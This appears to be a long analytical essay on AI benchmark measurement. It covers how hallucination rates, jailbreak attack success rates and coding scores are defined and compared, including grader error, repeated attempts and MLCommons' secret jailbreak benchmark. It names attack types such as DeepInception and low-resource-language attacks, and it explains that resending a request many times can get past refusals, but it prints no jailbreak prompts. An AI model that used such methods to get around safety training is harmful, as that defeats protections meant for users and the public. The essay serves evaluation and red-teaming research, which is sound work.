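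The denominator of those rates is not entirely clear, but they make more sense as shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest, than as shares of attempted answers. OpenAI wrote that PersonQA measures "accuracy on attempted answers", but if accuracy and the hallucination rate both covered only attempted answers, and each answer was either right or wrong, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 63% for o1, 92% for o3 and 84% for o4-mini. Shares of all questions would also fit OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate.

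On this assumption the other rates follow:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, out of attempted | Wrong, out of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

o3's error rate was about twice o1's over all questions but only 1.4 times o1's over attempted ones, so much of the increase came from o3 answering questions that o1 would have declined. The last column also changes which model looks worst, because o3 hardly ever abstained when it didn't know the answer. A headline writer could have used any of these comparisons if OpenAI had explained its figures well enough for readers to calculate them with confidence.

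Outsiders could still reasonably believe that o3 made more false claims than o1 on PersonQA. The result was unflattering to OpenAI's new models, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen the test to make them look good. The 17-point gap is also hard to put down to chance, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points even if PersonQA had only 100 questions.

Treating 33% as o3's general hallucination rate was much less reasonable. Willison knew of no further published details about the test and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. Without the questions, outsiders couldn't tell how obscure they were, whether the reference answers were correct, or how a competitor's model would do. A developer can answer the last point without publishing anything by running its private test on another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with each other's models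 in 2025, using some of their safety tests.

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and neither section includes PersonQA. OpenAI removes identifying details, has the new model respond, and counts how often the response contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, and in September that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

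The new test is at least as hard for outsiders to interpret as PersonQA, although it uses real conversations, which are closer to what users care about than trivia about people. OpenAI has an obvious privacy reason not to publish those conversations. The test's main metric is the share of responses that contain at least one error, which depends on how long the responses are. Suppose each factual claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. A response with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has a 45% chance. A model could therefore improve its score just by writing less. OpenAI adjusts for length in the health benchmarks in the same system cards, but it describes no such adjustment for hallucinations.

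The way OpenAI chose the conversations probably favors new models too. Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors in 10% of conversations, but not in the same ones. Among conversations where users caught the old model in an error, the old model has failed every time, while the new one should fail in only about 10%, so it looks far better even though the two are equally unreliable. When OpenAI runs both models afresh, the bias should shrink because the old model won't repeat every mistake, but some bias will remain if it tends to repeat some of them. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use. It says only that the flagged conversations come from users of its "prior models", so outsiders can't work out how much of Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from this selection.

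TruthfulQA had a similar bias against GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues kept questions that it had failed. They examined the problem by testing GPT-Neo and GPT-J, similar models from another developer that had not been used to select the questions. Among these too, the larger models did worse. Other researchers could repeat that check because the questions were public.

### AA-Omniscience and its public tenth

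Artificial Analysis's benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues published 600 of them, sampled to match the mix of topics in the full set, and kept the other 5,400 private to prevent contamination.

An automated agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The model under test gets no search tools, and its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A Google model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a standing for the four counts, the main score is

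Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A model scores 0 if it gives as many right answers as wrong ones, or if it declines every question. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of the 36 that Artificial Analysis tested. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get fully right. News reports have repeated the rate without the definition. In the excerpted benchmark results in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, for example, GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, which is 86% of the 43% it didn't get fully right, but readers could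 easily take the rate to mean that 86% of its answers were false.

The launch results for two models show how much the definition matters. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%. But GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku only 16%, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. If we set partially correct answers aside, 56% of GPT-5's definite answers were wrong, and so were 58% of Haiku's. Haiku declined to answer much more often, but its definite answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

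The current leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version released in October 2026, shows a similar contrast. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between those figures implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, or a little over half of those it doesn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards and probably gets its low rate by declining most questions. A developer of either kind of model could truthfully advertise a place near the top of an AA-Omniscience ranking.

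For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and it warns that most models score lower as a result. Their hallucination rates may not change, however. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and declines 20 has an index of 20 and a hallucination rate of 60%. Removing 20 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 50% to 37.5% and its index to 0, but its hallucination rate stays at 60% because the formula excludes correct answers. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 57% predates the new version, so it isn't directly comparable with Claude Fable 5.2's 79%. The real improvement is probably larger than the difference between those figures, since the newer test is harder.

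Outsiders can run the 600 public questions and use the published grading instructions, but sampling error limits what they can learn. If a model gets about a third of the questions right and a third wrong, as Claude 4.1 Opus roughly did, its index on 600 questions has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. At launch, the difference between the leading model and a model that never answered would have fallen within that margin. The public set has only about 14 questions per topic, so Jackson and colleagues advise against using it to rank models on particular topics or domains.

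Because Artificial Analysis runs both sets, it can check for contamination more cleanly than Scale AI could with SWE-Bench Pro, whose public and commercial tasks came from different kinds of software. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, public and private scores had a correlation of 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. Widespread memorization of the public questions would have raised the public scores. Some of the agreement is by design, since Jackson and colleagues chose public questions on which the models of the time scored about the same as on the full set. The average could also hide contamination in individual models. If one of the 86 models had gained 17 points from memorized questions, the average would have moved by only 0.2.

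The published grading instructions also let readers find faults in the grader. Under one rule, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but in a worked example, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. The instructions also accept 1.75 meters as the height of a man who is 1.73 meters tall, although the rules require numbers to match to the last significant figure. These contradictions probably affect few answers, but they matter for the index, which gives a point for a correct answer and none for a partially correct one. Nobody outside OpenAI could look for such faults in PersonQA.

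The grader has the same long-term weakness as GPT-judge. Outsiders have its instructions, but it runs on a preview model hosted by Google, which can withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-3. Jackson and colleagues chose the model because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. They don't report how often it agreed, so there is no published agreement rate to compare a replacement against.

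### Other ways to divide a benchmark

In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, which reduced OpenAI's 4,326 SimpleQA questions to 1,000 by removing duplicates, questions with doubtful reference answers and some questions on overrepresented topics. The whole benchmark is public, so anyone can rerun it, but developers can also train on it. Its name can cause the same confusion as MATH-500's. Results on both versions of SimpleQA can be summarized with an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For the two OpenAI models in the worked example, the F-score is 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, whereas accuracy ranks o4-mini higher.

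Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, from 2024, tests whether a model's response is faithful to a document it is given. Google published half of the requests and kept the other half for its leaderboard. Three models from competing developers originally graded the responses.

| Benchmark | Size at release | Public items | Original grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4,326 questions | All | An OpenAI model |
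| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 questions | All | An OpenAI model |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 questions | 600 | A Google model |
| FACTS Grounding | 1,719 requests | 860 | Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |

Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and answering questions about documents, measures something close to what FACTS Grounding measures. Its leaderboard gives the share of a model's summaries that contain claims the source document doesn't support. A low rate shows that a model can stick to a text in front of it, but is weak evidence of whether it will invent facts when answering from memory. Vectara grades the summaries with its own model. It has released an open version of that model but keeps newer versions for its commercial service, so outsiders can reproduce the method more easily than the exact scores.

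The first version of Vectara's leaderboard, in 2023, gave each model about 1,000 short documents to summarize, but calculated hallucination rates from only the 831 that every model had summarized, because some models refused some documents. Comparing all the models on the same documents is fairer than letting each one skip difficult items. But a refusal by one model could remove a document from every model's score, so a model's hallucination rate could change when a competitor joined the leaderboard.

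## Can two jailbreak success rates be compared?

Like a hallucination rate, an attack success rate depends on the grader and the denominator. It also depends on how many times the tester tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common definition for n harmful requests with up to K responses to each:

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ)

Here yᵢₜ is the model's response to request qᵢ on attempt t, and J is the grader, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. A request counts as a success if at least one attempt succeeds. If a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 50 requests and gets exactly one success on 30 requests and none on the other 20, the attack success rate is 60%, although only 3% of the 1,000 responses succeeded.

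Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two jailbreak success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, which no competent medical trial would do. They find that jailbreak researchers often make the equivalent comparison.

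### How repeated attempts change the rate

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, the chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90, even though the model is equally safe on every attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attacks on the same Llama 2 model from Meta. The inventors of the newer attack reported a success rate of 89% for it and 31% for an established rival. They generated 392 responses per request with the new attack and graded the most promising one, but graded a single response for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, so the two reported rates are not enough to tell whether the new attack is better.

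Readers can't convert a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate either, because the result depends on how success is spread across requests. A model that always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest has a single-attempt rate of 20%, and so does a model that complies with each request 20% of the time. After 49 attempts per request, the first model's rate is still 20% and the second's is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 models. Under most of the sampling settings they tried, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20%, while the rate over 49 attempts varied widely.

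A fair baseline therefore needs as many attempts as the attack gets. An earlier study gave 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request but tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each to one of the study's safest models and reached a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on that model. The two teams used different graders, so the five-point difference is approximate, but repetition alone seems to achieve most of what the best attack did.

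Nguyen and colleagues show that the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On the open model Vicuna, an attack called rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses per request, while another called DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single response per request. When they capped both at five responses per request, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. They can't attribute the whole reversal to the cap, because they also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one.

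Attacks have other settings, and researchers often report the best result they found. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that best-case rates from different papers may not be comparable, because some attacks are more sensitive to their settings than others. Papers that report several variants of an attack seldom show which requests each variant succeeded on, so readers can't work out how many requests at least one variant succeeded on.

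One alternative is to measure how much an attacker has to spend. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reports testing four leading models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This approach avoids an arbitrary limit on attempts, but a grader still has to decide when the model has helped.

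### One set of attacks, three graders

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. They applied three graders:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals.
- A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score and counts anything above 0.5.
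- A larger model, Qwen3-30B, follows the scoring instructions from Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A refusal scores 0. The model rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, and the score is (s + c − 2)/8. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success.

The 50 requests and three models make 150 cases per attack:

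| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 144 (96.0%) | 94 (62.7%) | 4 (2.7%) |
| DeepInception | 99 (66.0%) | 0 (0%) | 56 (37.3%) |
| Persuasive prompts | 93 (62.0%) | 10 (6.7%) | 79 (52.7%) |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Of eight attacks, the one using low-resource languages (those with little training text) ranks first under keyword matching and the classifier but last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses given to the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these translations as successes because they contain no refusal. No single correction could reconcile the three graders, because the classifier gives the language attack a much higher success rate than Qwen3-30B does, and DeepInception a much lower one.

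Weak graders and repeated attempts compound each other's effects. Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unmodified, 100 times each. With one attempt per request, the success rate was zero under all three graders. With 100 attempts, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. Some responses that passed were incoherent. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of harmless responses, 100 independent attempts per request would produce an apparent success rate of 87% against a model that never complied.

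The study has no human labels for individual responses, so it can't establish how often each grader was wrong. One author's informal reading put the rate in the repeated-request experiment at about 42%, which is closest to Qwen3-30B's figure. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance, and their records don't fully specify which responses each grader received. Qwen3-30B also helped to run two of the attacks that it later graded. The three models are far weaker than current leading systems, so the rates are weak evidence about those systems. None of these limitations plausibly accounts for a 93-point gap between two graders, much of which is due to the translated requests.

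### Six graders against human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides the missing human labels, though for different responses. Mu ran six published graders on two labeled datasets, one of 400 responses and one of 330. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with the human labels most often on both datasets (92.3% and 95.2%). The StrongREJECT rubric came second (89.5% and 93.0%).

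The second dataset excludes outright refusals, which leaves the harder cases. Human labelers counted 73 of its 330 responses as successes. Mu reports percentages, from which the underlying counts follow:

| Grader | Successes counted | Wrongly counted | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 80 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench's grader | 85 | 30 | 18 |

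The attack success rate would be 22% by the human labels and 23%, 24% or 26% by these three graders. That is reassuring for comparisons between papers that use one of them, but the rates are this close partly by luck. JailbreakBench's grader made 48 mistakes, most of which cancelled out. On responses to a different attack, its mistakes might all raise the rate or all lower it.

Both of Mu's datasets are in English, so they can't settle which grader was right about the low-resource languages. Each dataset also comes from the team behind one of the six graders, so it might favor that team's idea of success. JADES did best on both its own team's dataset and the other team's, so such a bias probably doesn't explain its lead. Five of the graders ran on the same underlying model, which makes the comparison between methods fairer, but they may perform differently as originally released. Mu did not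 test keyword matching, which *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found to be both the most common method in 37 jailbreak papers and the most error-prone.

### Are published rates too high?

Souly and colleagues concluded that earlier graders significantly overstated success compared with human judgement. One reason is that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, so even when it stops refusing, its answer is useless. Huang and colleagues wrote a checklist of what a harmful answer would have to contain for each request in their benchmark. The best of ten attacks scored about 30%, although success rates above 90% had previously been reported for some of them. Part of that drop comes from a change in the definition of success. Huang and colleagues' score is the average share of checklist points that a response covers, so an attack that covered half the points on 60% of requests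 and none on the rest would score 30%. If covering half the points counted as a success, the same attack would score 60%.

Success rates also fall if the harmful answer has to be correct. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter grader to responses that three existing datasets label as successes. The grader rejects between 22.1% and 51.0% of them for factual errors, irrelevance or faulty structure. The samples are small, at 49 to 68 responses per dataset. A model can have a low success rate under this standard because it readily attempts harmful tasks but fails at them, and a more capable version might succeed.

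Automated graders can err in the other direction too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) uses 596 human-labeled responses from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing attacks and refusals. HarmBench's own classifier found 97.4% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were not successes, so it overcounted successes by about 17%. Three general chat models used as graders found between 6% and 65% of the real successes, which would have made the same attacks look much weaker.

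*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that, among 618 responses, a human annotator counted 494 successes and the automated grader counted 402. The researchers had mostly picked responses on which the grader was undecided, so the sample exaggerates how often the grader and the annotator disagree. Replacing the grader's labels with the human ones raised the attack success rate by at most 6 percentage points for any safeguard.

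A constant error would do limited damage to comparisons, because it would affect every model equally. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens when it doesn't. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts, then for single attempts

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half of the harmful requests, and the grader is right 80% of the time about both. On the first model's responses, the grader catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second model's responses, those figures are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second model looks 14 points less safe only because the grader makes different errors on its responses. Chouldechova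 and colleagues also cite a real case, in which two graders frequently misread a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend that researchers report grader accuracy separately for each model and attack.

Some of these problems can be fixed if the responses were saved. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page provides the final responses from five jailbreak methods, with different graders' verdicts stored separately. Anyone can regrade those responses under one standard, as with saved TruthfulQA answers.

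### Which requests do researchers run?

Few researchers run whole jailbreak benchmarks. AdvBench contains 520 requests, although the AdvBench paper gives the number as 500, as *SEMA* (2026) notes. Many teams use a subset of 50, which *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) still described in November 2026 as the most common benchmark for attacks that need no access to a model's internals. The subset's creators chose the 50 requests to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates. This makes each test more informative, but the subset is not a random sample, unlike MATH-500, so a success rate on it can't be used as an estimate of the rate on the full benchmark.

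*HarmBench* (2024) has 510 requests, 400 text-only and 110 involving images, officially split into validation and test sets. The test set contains 320 text items. *SEMA* runs only the "standard" category, leaving out requests that involve copyright or additional context, while *For Research Purpose Only* uses an 80-item set. Both results could appear under the heading "HarmBench". *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) takes 60 requests from the official small version of StrongREJECT.

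A subset can be a better test than the full set. *SEMA* describes an attacking model trained on a random 80% of AdvBench, but most of its tables report results on all 520 requests to match earlier work. Most of the score therefore comes from requests the attacker saw in training. This contamination on the attacker's side could make the attack look stronger than it would be on new requests. The held-out 20% would be a cleaner test.

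Agreement between benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some benchmarks share requests. *JailbreakBench* (2024) contains 100 harmful requests, of which 18% come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so an attack's results on the three benchmarks are not fully independent.

Some requests are poor tests of safety. Huang and colleagues collected 1,823 questions from six datasets and found that some were too vague to answer or gave models no reason to refuse. They kept 200 and rewrote most of them. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that another study had labeled as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category, but answering a harmless question does not mean a model has been jailbroken.

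### What no successes in 50 can establish

A developer who tries 50 harmful requests and gets no harmful responses has an attack success rate of 0%. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it were 5.8%, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 0.942^50, or about 5%. So with 95% confidence the developer can rule out only rates above 5.8%. The limit falls as the number of requests grows:

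| Requests tried, none successful | Example of a set this size | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | One hazard in MLCommons' v1.0 | 11.7% |
| 50 | AdvBench subset | 5.8% |
| 60 | StrongREJECT subset | 4.9% |
| 100 | JailbreakBench | 3.0% |
| 320 | HarmBench text test items | 0.9% |
| 520 | AdvBench | 0.6% |

These limits assume that the requests are a random sample of the ones that matter. The AdvBench subset is not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The limits also apply only to the success rate as that tester measured it, with the same grader and number of attempts.

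*The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, a formula for the margin of error that still works when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. The usual textbook formula gives a margin of zero when there are no successes, which implies certainty. For no successes in 50 attempts, the Wilson interval is 0% to 7.1%. Its upper end is higher than 5.8% because it allows for error in both directions.

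*The Great Pretender* runs 1,000 prompts five times each and counts the results as 5,000 observations. Five runs of the same prompt tend to turn out alike, so the real margin of error is probably wider than the formula gives. Running 50 prompts 100 times each would also produce 5,000 responses, but it wouldn't show how the model handles other prompts.

Small sets also make it hard to rank attacks or models. If two attacks each succeed about half the time on 50 requests, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points when the results are treated as independent. Testing both attacks on the same requests can narrow the margin, but only if the researchers publish the result for each request. A five-point lead would be enough for first place in many tables but is well within a 20-point margin, unlike DeepInception's 50-point lead in the revised comparison.

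### MLCommons' first jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons has tried to solve the comparison problem by testing every system with the same requests, attacks and grader, while keeping part of the test secret. Its work builds on AILuminate, a safety benchmark of requests for harmful content made without any jailbreak. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that AILuminate launched with more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and that the tested models had no advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the grader. MLCommons divides the prompts into a public practice set of about 12,000 and a private official set.

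*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, October 2025) introduced version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark. The researchers sent 1,200 public AILuminate prompts to 39 open-weight text models, then sent versions modified by known attacks. The share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a difference MLCommons calls the resilience gap. All 39 models did worse under attack, and 35 dropped by at least one grade.

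Readers cannot identify the models, because MLCommons' public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, lists them only as "De-Identified System 1" to "De-Identified System 39". Goel and colleagues number the attacks instead of naming them, and they withhold the papers the attacks came from. They drew up a list of 100 candidate models and skipped any that failed to run, which they considered harmless because the results were anonymous. Because the models are anonymous, the benchmark can support a general claim that known jailbreaks weaken open models, but nobody can use it to choose between two products. MLCommons described the grader's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

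Even the general result depends on which attacks are included. Goel and colleagues weight every attack equally, but their strongest attacks had a large effect and their weakest had almost none. Adding more weak attacks would shrink the resilience gap without making any model safer.

### Version 1.0 and its missing twelfth attack

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) published version 0.7, a system for classifying attacks rather than a benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) followed in October 2026. It names the eight open-weight models tested and reports an overall grade and resilience gap for each. The tests used 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards.

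| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text models tested | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Harmful requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Unsafe responses without an attack | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe responses under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Resilience gap, in percentage points | 19.8 | 7.6 |
| Unsafe responses that the grader missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses that the grader flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |

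Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as evidence that models became safer in a year, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed.

Readers also cannot compare the 18.65% with an ordinary attack success rate. Maple and colleagues divide unsafe responses by all responses, whereas the formula at the start of this section counts a request as a success if any attempt works. If each of eleven attacks had an independent 18.65% chance of succeeding on every request, at least one would succeed on about 90% of requests. The true figure is probably lower, since some models resist much better than others, but it could easily be several times 18.65%.

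Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but report results for eleven. They excluded the twelfth, the only one in the category "content framing and deception", because they found a limitation in the grader during validation. They disclose this omission, but explain it too briefly for outsiders to judge the reason. Including the twelfth attack could have put the overall success rate anywhere from 17%, if it always failed, to 25%, if it always succeeded. The human-labeled responses used to check the grader also contain no examples of two attacks added late to the benchmark, so the grader's accuracy on those attacks is unknown.

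The grader's published error rates are hard to reconcile with the benchmark's results. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and a larger share of unsafe ones, should flag at least 37.9% of all responses, even from a perfectly safe model. The benchmark's unsafe-response rate under attack is 18.65%. The grader must therefore have flagged less than 19% of the safe responses in the benchmark, perhaps because the labeled set contained harder cases. The lower false-positive rate is good for the benchmark, but the mismatch means that readers can't use the published error rates to correct its scores. Maple and colleagues say that the unsafe-response rates should not be treated as precise, but argue that the grader is stable enough for relative grades.

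### Safer under attack?

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without an attack: Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations. A model may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. It may fail to understand the modified request and reply harmlessly. Or it may give a harmful answer in a disguised form that the grader can't read. Recognizing jailbreaks would be a real safeguard, although it might also block harmless requests. The failure to understand might disappear in a more capable model, and a disguised harmful answer would make the model look safer than it is. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

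The gap averages 7.57 points but differs sharply by model size. It averages about 21 points for the three smaller models and, if all eight models count equally, must average slightly below zero for the five larger ones. The headline finding that attacks weaken safeguards therefore rests largely on three small models. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used in generating prompts for one attack and selecting the settings for others, which may have made it look more vulnerable. Maple and colleagues disclose this and estimate that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

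Results for individual hazards are based on few requests. Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, the largest increase of any hazard, but the first figure is only 3 of 192 responses. The rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The rates without an attack also do not represent harmful requests in general, because Maple and colleagues kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve models in a screening round, and then favored those that most models had handled safely.

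### The case for withholding the attacks

MLCommons does not publish the names of the version 1.0 attacks, the modified prompts, the code, or the grader's models and instructions. It also withholds each model's results by hazard and by type of attack. Maple and colleagues cite the risks of misuse and contamination. Misuse is a particular concern with open-weight models because developers can't patch copies people have already downloaded. Developers could also tune a model to satisfy a known grader. Because a published result can't be withdrawn, the team judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical effect.

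Preventing contamination seems a stronger reason to keep the attacks secret than preventing misuse. All the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so a determined attacker could find them elsewhere, although a tested collection with working code would save a good deal of effort. Secrecy does more to keep developers from training on the benchmark, but the protection is incomplete because the 264 underlying requests come from AILuminate's public practice set. A developer could have trained a model to refuse the plain versions of these requests, which would make it look safer without an attack and might make its resilience gap look worse. MLCommons plans to draw requests from the private official set in version 1.1.

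Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by hazard for a different reason. They think results this sensitive need a margin of error, and they can't yet calculate one that accounts for their grader's mistakes. Child-safety experts told them that individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish these in the future. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects to keep publishing only averages across models.

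The eight models faced the same requests, attacks and grader, so their overall results are easier to compare than rates from eight separate papers. Outsiders still have to trust that the attacks worked as intended and that the grader scored the models consistently. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorized auditors and researchers. By the time of publication, one of its member organizations had reviewed the attack code, and a separate confidential pilot has used MLCommons prompts.

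## How much can dropped tasks change a capability score?

When a tester states how many tasks were left out, anyone can calculate the most that the omission could have changed the score. For Dose-100, with 20 of its 100 questions dropped, the full score could have been anywhere from 72% to 92%. The best-documented real case is much milder and involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench picked from the original benchmark in 2024. As in SWE-bench Pro, hidden tests are used to check whether a model's patch works.

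### The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 69.1% for the earlier model o3. Both scores cover only 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI explains in one note that the other 23 "could not run on our infrastructure" and in another that their reference solutions, the fixes human programmers wrote, did not reliably pass there. The second explanation is more informative, because if a reference solution fails the tests on a tester's servers, a correct patch from a model would probably fail too.

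Other testers had the same trouble. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI says the typical causes are tests that need network access and tasks that specify incompatible software versions. It blocks network access during its runs to stop models from looking up the answers, which may explain some of its omissions. Anthropic fixed the problems on its side and used all 500 tasks for later models.

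OpenAI named all 23 tasks it dropped from GPT-5's evaluation, and the same 23 appear in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published four months earlier. It is therefore very unlikely that OpenAI chose them to raise GPT-5's score. They aren't a random sample either. Seven come from the plotting library Matplotlib and only two from the web framework Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

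### The range for the full score

Suppose a model solves a share p of the n tasks that the tester ran, out of N in the benchmark. It has solved pn tasks. Of the N − n tasks that the tester didn't run, it might have solved none or all of them, so

pn/N ≤ full score ≤ (pn + N − n)/N.

The range is (N − n)/N wide, whatever the model's score. With 23 of 500 tasks missing, the range is 4.6 percentage points. With Epoch AI's 16 missing it is 3.2 points, and with the 11 missing for Claude Sonnet 3.7 it is 2.2 points.

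GPT-5 solved about 357 of its 477 tasks. Its score on all 500 would have been 71.4% if it had failed the other 23 and 76.0% if it had solved them. The published 74.9% is 3.5 points above the bottom of that range and 1.1 points below the top, and any strong model's published score will also be closer to the top.

OpenAI had calculated the lower end itself for GPT-4.1, where the published 54.6% becomes 52.1% if the 23 tasks count as failures. The upper end is 56.7%. OpenAI didn't give the equivalent lower figure in the GPT-5 post, but it disclosed everything needed to calculate it.

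The missing tasks mattered most in comparisons with a competitor. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5, with a score of 74.5% on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's published score was 0.4 points higher, but 74.5% is within the range of scores GPT-5 could have had on all 500. To stay ahead, GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks, or 70%, which is only slightly below its success rate on the rest. The published scores therefore could not show which model had done better.

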